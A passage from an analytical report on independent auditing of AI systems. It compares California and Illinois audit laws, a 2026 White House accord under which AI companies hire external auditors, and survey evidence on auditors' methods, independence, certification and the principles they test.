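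The legislature also rewrote the rules on moving between an auditor and an auditee. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its digest, the enacted version replaces the first rule with a ban on seeking, soliciting, negotiating for or accepting a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit. It replaces the second with a ban on auditors who have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity.

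The earlier version would have made an auditor wait a year after reviewing a frontier developer before joining the company. The enacted version lets her apply as soon as the audit ends. It is stricter in one way, because it covers job-hunting during the audit as well as accepting an offer. But it is clearly weaker on balance, because an auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward might be lenient, even if she never discusses the job with anyone.

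One argument for the change is that few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and some might refuse the work if it barred them from jobs with their main employers for a year. The general test for past employment could also disqualify someone the fixed rule would have allowed, such as a person who left the company 13 months ago but remains close to its managers. But this test is harder to enforce, because honest people can disagree about which relationships would impair an auditor's judgement.

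Licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules on reporting information to the agency and from the law's standards of independence, objectivity and integrity. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. The exemption saves accountants from following two sets of ethical rules. It also gives accounting firms, which already dominate audits under the Digital Services Act, an advantage over small technical firms, although an accountant's licence does not show that its holder can test a model.

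Another California bill, SB 813, proposed by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI models. In the bill's 2025 version, developers certified by such a body would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries, giving them a reason to seek checks without a mandate. But if the body had been too lenient, an injured person could have lost a case because of its mistake.

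### The White House accord

President Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards in the two-page document:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
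- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's external auditor has to answer a better question than the Illinois auditor does, because a developer might follow its framework exactly and still have controls that fail, as the hypothetical benefits office did. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

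The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House published that evening. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

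Companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before they need the standards that the auditor would presumably use. A good auditor could point out weak standards while the company is drafting them, but one that helped write them would later be reviewing its own work. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December.

The list of deadlines doesn't name any auditors. Anthropic might count one of the outside evaluators it already works with, such as METR, as an auditor. Whether METR would qualify is unclear, because the accord allows "an auditor or evaluator" but the December list mentions only an auditor.

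Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might give a team of specialists access to its unreleased models for three months, while the other might pay for a review of some documents by the consultancy that designed its controls.

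Evaluators had proposed answers to some of these questions 11 days before the signing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside frontier developers. It calls for evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and that accept no payment dependent on their findings. It also calls for them to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their work. The signatories want companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. That would be useful for questions on which informed people differ, such as how much of Anthropic's speed-up is due to AI. Many signatories could expect work under such rules, but the conditions would also restrict how they earn money.

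| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer | Registered auditors, with partial exemptions for accountants | An independent external auditor or evaluator, not defined further |
| Criteria | The Act's section on safety frameworks, and so largely the developer's own framework | None for judging AI systems | Whether the developer's controls work, with no common test |
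| Access | The Act includes access requirements | Left to the auditor and auditee | Left to the auditor and developer |
| Publication | A summary and redacted report within 30 days | Information about auditors; the audit report goes to the auditee | Reports go to a committee of the developer's board |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | None |

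Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. Developers could eventually choose auditors from the register that California will set up, although California itself doesn't require audits. The first Illinois audits are due a year before that register has to open, so developers will have to choose their first auditors without it.

### Other proposals

Virginia has been more cautious than either state, with a study of licensing under HB 797. Some bills pending in Congress would rely less on auditors chosen by developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator but set no binding safety standards. None of the three would override stronger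 state laws, so the Illinois audits would continue.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled the organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers. Such a body could write common tests much faster than a legislature, but it would also let the companies influence the tests, which is the main objection to leaving the AI Act's criteria to standards committees.

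### Should audits wait for standards?

Freeman Mathis & Gary describe compulsory audits as contentious among some industry groups. The main argument against them is that they are premature. Auditors of frontier models have no settled equivalent of the agreed standards, licences and supervisor that financial auditors have, and researchers regard the two highest levels of assurance they have proposed as not yet feasible. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If the law requires audits anyway, companies may buy the cheapest, and the public may trust unreliable reports. New York City's audits of hiring software support this argument, since one used randomly generated scores.

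The opposite view is that mandates create standards, because few people will develop detailed methods for audits that nobody has to buy. The history of financial auditing offers some support. In the 1930s, Congress began requiring independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public, before American accountants had formal auditing standards. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported millions of dollars' worth of inventory that did not exist and that its auditors had never physically checked. The profession soon made checking inventory a normal part of an audit. But it took a fraud to bring about that improvement, and a comparable failure at a frontier developer could do far more damage.

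Waiting for standards also has drawbacks. Late standards helped delay the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The Digital Services Act's audits, by contrast, started with few benchmarks, and the Commission supplied some on child protection while the audits were under way.

On this evidence, starting early is better, provided someone is responsible for improving the rules. New York City has kept the same calculation since its audits began, despite the weaknesses researchers found. Illinois has assigned its emergency management agency to issue guidance and prepare annual reports, in consultation with the attorney general. The agency could compare the first audits and explain which methods were too weak. It could also ask developers to replace phrases such as "appropriate testing" with something an auditor can check. Under the accord, the companies have agreed to meet regularly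 to set standards, but no outsider has the authority to reject those standards.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, is more concerned with design than timing. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The warning about neglected harms fits the Illinois law quite well. Its safety frameworks are about catastrophic risks, so an auditor could report full compliance at a company whose chatbot encourages self-harm. SB 813's legal protection for certified developers is an example of protecting companies more than people.

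Audit firms generally want to do the audits and want standards for them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. She calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. These proposals are sensible, and researchers who don't sell audits have made similar ones. But Schellman would benefit if auditors had to be accredited, because it already holds some accreditations and many technical evaluators hold none.

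Desai accepts that assurance professionals and technical evaluators each lack some of the skills an audit needs. She cites a joint service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly testing would suit frontier models better than an annual audit, since a developer may release several models in a year. She also warns that expensive requirements could exclude smaller developers. The Illinois revenue threshold avoids that problem but leaves those developers unaudited.

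The accord's auditors should start work about a year before the Illinois audits begin, and the same firms will probably compete for both. If their first contracts let a developer choose the audit's scope and keep the report private, firms that later insist on better terms in Illinois may lose work to those that don't. The attorney general could reduce that risk by announcing before 2028 what kind of audit the state will reject.

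## What surveys of audits and auditors have found

The firms that compete for the Illinois audits will come from a field with few agreed methods. Studies of many audits suggest that the cases described so far are typical in this respect and in who pays. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that the auditee pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. But the cases are unusual in that someone did the audits and published the results.

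### What deserves the name "audit"

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, reviews audits of system integration, meaning how a model works with other software, its users and its surroundings. The reviewers searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents they already had. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58.

Of the 58 documents, 38 propose a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one (65.5%, though the figure in the review's discussion section is "over 66%"). The documents contain more than 28 approaches, which are said to assess 33 different qualities. More than half specify no auditor role, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. In about two-thirds, several people share the work, often with no indication of who leads the audit or is responsible for its conclusion.

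The reviewers took their criteria for an audit from aerospace. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had no training in countering the resulting errors. Aircraft certification requires an external, independent auditor and a traceable process under a standard. It also requires auditors to test for faults at the level where they occur, so they must test the whole system for system-level faults.

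The condition about levels is easy to miss. An auditor who measured only the error rate of the hospital's ranking software would not notice that the nurse's checks were too rushed to work. The reviewers found this problem in a study presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer. The study measured only how well the model classified images.

Most of the 58 documents fail the conditions on independence and standards, so the reviewers conclude that they describe something closer to evaluations than audits. All of them meet the condition on levels, but only because the reviewers selected documents that covered more than the model.

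An audit can meet a standard and still be uninformative, as EY's review of YouTube's age checks was.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines audits much more broadly, as any independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, if its purpose is accountability. A company's own staff can do such an audit if they work separately from the engineers. The paper calls any auditor with a contract with the auditee "internal", so EY would be an internal auditor of YouTube, although it counts as independent under the Digital Services Act. These differences in definition make percentages from different surveys hard to compare.

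The scoping review also can't show how commercial auditors work. It covers only documents in English, mostly from academic databases, and about a third concern health care. It would miss a consultancy that audits hiring tools but publishes nothing about its methods.

### What auditors reported in 2022

The best evidence on working auditors comes from an older study, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). Costanza-Chock and co-authors identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit.

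Only 7% of the auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. Most (80%) had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 (65%) said they lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time. A random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 79%, but this sample was not random, and most respondents were in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU.

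Most auditors (82%) agreed in principle that they should publish results, or at least some documentation. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven provided documentation and four provided results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more.

In 2022, 75% of respondents described regulation of AI audits as absent or barely present. Since then, New York City and the EU have begun requiring some auditees to publish results, and large platforms in the EU must respond to critical findings. Audit methods seem to have advanced less than regulation, judging by how few documents in the scoping review refer to any standard.

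Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe four kinds of remaining obstacle:

- Technical: some models are too opaque for an auditor to trace how they reach an output.
- Organisational: developers often treat documentation as slow and optional.
- Methodological: auditors lack agreed tools, measures and training.
- Regulatory: laws state abstract requirements and give independent auditors little protection from lawsuits.

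One definition of auditability is a system's capacity for independent assessment against set standards. A system can meet this definition without anyone being able to explain its model. For example, if a hospital logged every patient ranking and the software version that produced it, an auditor could test the rankings even if nobody knew why the software had put a particular patient last.

Their chapter is a narrative review with no sample, so it cannot establish which obstacle matters most. The auditors in the 2022 survey ranked cost and organisations' reluctance to be audited highest. Better technical tools would not overcome that reluctance, which several interviewees attributed to companies' fear of legal liability for problems they knew about.

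### Which audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined selected audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. They found that only some of the audits led to changes in the systems or in policy. Academic audits had the most visible effects when researchers named the company publicly and news outlets, activists or regulators took up the results.

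Few academics seem to have aimed for such effects. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 14% of abstracts contained the word "accountability", while 32.5% contained some form of the word "bias". Counting words is a crude method, but Birhane and colleagues also found that researchers rarely demanded specific reforms.

Outside universities, the British legal nonprofit Foxglove helped to overturn the use of an algorithm that graded school exams and to stop another that sorted visa applications. Journalists' investigations led to lawsuits and regulatory action. The effects of audits that for-profit firms did for clients were mostly unclear, partly because some of the work was confidential.

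*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites Birhane and colleagues for the claim that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes, such as a British fine on TikTok for misusing children's data. "Often" is too strong, because nobody can calculate a success rate from their work. They chose prominent examples from each field and counted many kinds of impact, including media coverage.

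Auditors also have fewer tools for work that might bring about change. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools, including software, guides and databases, and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or campaigning for changes. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own.

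Ojewale and colleagues searched in English, stopped in September 2023 and recruited many interviewees through their own contacts. Their catalogue does not measure how well the tools work. A small number of tools may not always indicate a shortage, since auditors can do some tasks without a special tool, such as publicising a finding by phoning a reporter.

### Certificates for auditors

AI auditors have no equivalent of an accountant's licence. A practitioner told ICAEW, the accountants' institute, that "there's no university course for this" and that people teach themselves at their own pace (*Where will AI assurance skills come from?*).

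Several organisations offer certificates. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The exam covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. The IAPP, which began as an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance, with an exam on laws, standards and how to manage AI. People who hold it may run a company's AI programme without ever auditing one. Both exams are multiple-choice, so passing them does not show that someone can design and run a test like the planted-error one at the invented benefits office.

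The IAPP has also begun to define the jobs that require such knowledge. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduced a set of roles and skills in September 2026, covering both executives and specialists.

Some audit firms also teach. BABL AI sells both algorithm audits and governance training, according to the company's own publication, *BABL AI Recognized by Ada Lovelace Institute as a Key Voice* (Werner, 2025). A practising firm may teach useful skills, but rival firms have little reason to accept its judgment of who is competent.

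In 2022, respondents to the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked a law requiring audits first among 13 possible regulations and put formal accreditation of auditors in the bottom three. This ranking made sense when few organisations had to commission an audit. Now that more must, buyers who cannot judge an auditor's skill have a greater need for credible accreditation.

### Britain's plan for a profession

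In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering practitioners, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to start with practitioners, and named auditing as a possible first specialism because it is more mature than other AI assurance work.

The government thought the market was not ready for certifying methods or accrediting firms. Certifying methods can be slow and expensive, and comparable certification in cybersecurity takes six months to a year on average. Certification could also suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. Accrediting firms would require general rules for companies that sell very different services. These are good reasons for caution, but a skilled auditor can still do poor work for a firm that allows too little time or depends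 on one client.

The government did not launch a consortium to develop the profession until June 2026, nine months after the roadmap (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the members include the national accreditation service, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

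In its first year, the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering people, a skills framework, and a list of the information auditors need from those they audit. It will also recommend data standards and next steps for the profession. If it keeps to that schedule, these should be ready around June 2027.

By September 2026, work on the code and the skills framework was under way, but the field still had no agreed competency framework or professional body, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to help make claims about AI systems comparable. The government had promised £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to take applications from spring 2026, but in September techUK still described the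 fund as about to open.

Some members have a commercial interest in the result. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and would be an obvious candidate to run one. BSI sells tests of AI systems and will help write the skills framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the accreditation service can partly balance these interests, but the published list of core members includes no group that represents people affected by AI decisions.

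The code will also be voluntary, so a firm could ignore it and still sell audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines whether customer demand could make up for a lack of regulation. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports that paper's conclusion that organisations would first need shared definitions and practices. techUK says that investors, insurers and buyers increasingly ask for evidence of assurance. If they insisted on registered auditors, a voluntary register could become almost compulsory for firms that want their business. Such a register could also test competence, which California's will not.

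### Which principles auditors test

The scoping review counted how many of its 58 documents claim to assess each quality. The table compares these counts with the seven requirements of ALTAI, the European expert group's assessment list. The match is approximate because the review uses its own categories. One document can count towards several categories.

| ALTAI requirement | Documents that assess the closest qualities |
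|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Technical performance 40; robustness 28; safety 13 |
| Transparency | Transparency 33; explainability 11 |
| Accountability | Accountability 28; recourse and redress 9 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Lack of bias 26; fairness 18; non-discrimination 15 |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy 11 |
| Human agency and oversight | Oversight 4; autonomy 4 |
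| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability 1 |

Only four documents (6.9%) assess human oversight, ALTAI's first requirement. The reviewers had selected documents that covered more than the model itself, so the share is probably lower among AI audits in general. But the reviewers define oversight narrowly, as whether people have clear authority over decisions and use it, and some documents may cover related questions under accountability. Most of the documents are proposals, so the 40 that list technical performance do not represent 40 completed tests.

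The 2022 survey found a similar but smaller gap. Of the auditors, 78% said they assessed accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, and 52% said they assessed processes for reporting harm or appealing decisions. Auditors may have overstated the less common work. For example, 19 of 46 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two provided documentation that they had done so.

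One reason for the gap is that auditors have more ready-made measures for models than for full systems. The scoping review cites a study by Rismani and co-authors, which found that over 57% of responsible-AI measures apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. An auditor can calculate a model's accuracy in an afternoon if the data are available, but the test of the invented benefits office took six months and needed its managers' cooperation.

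Principles can also conflict. Verma and colleagues describe how openness can be at odds with protecting security or intellectual property. The same tension affects the sorting rules that Canada's immigration department may keep secret.

Neither explanation works well for sustainability, since an auditor could start with the electricity bill. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen industry professionals and link problems with environmental impact, human oversight and other areas to companies adopting AI faster than anyone has developed ways to evaluate it. Another likely reason is that few clients request these audits and few laws require them. An executive at pymetrics told the 2022 researchers that clients had no legal duty to check for bias against very small protected groups, and New York's auditors have mostly done only the legal minimum. Requiring organisations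 to report how many wrong recommendations their staff catch would therefore probably improve human oversight more than publishing another audit framework.
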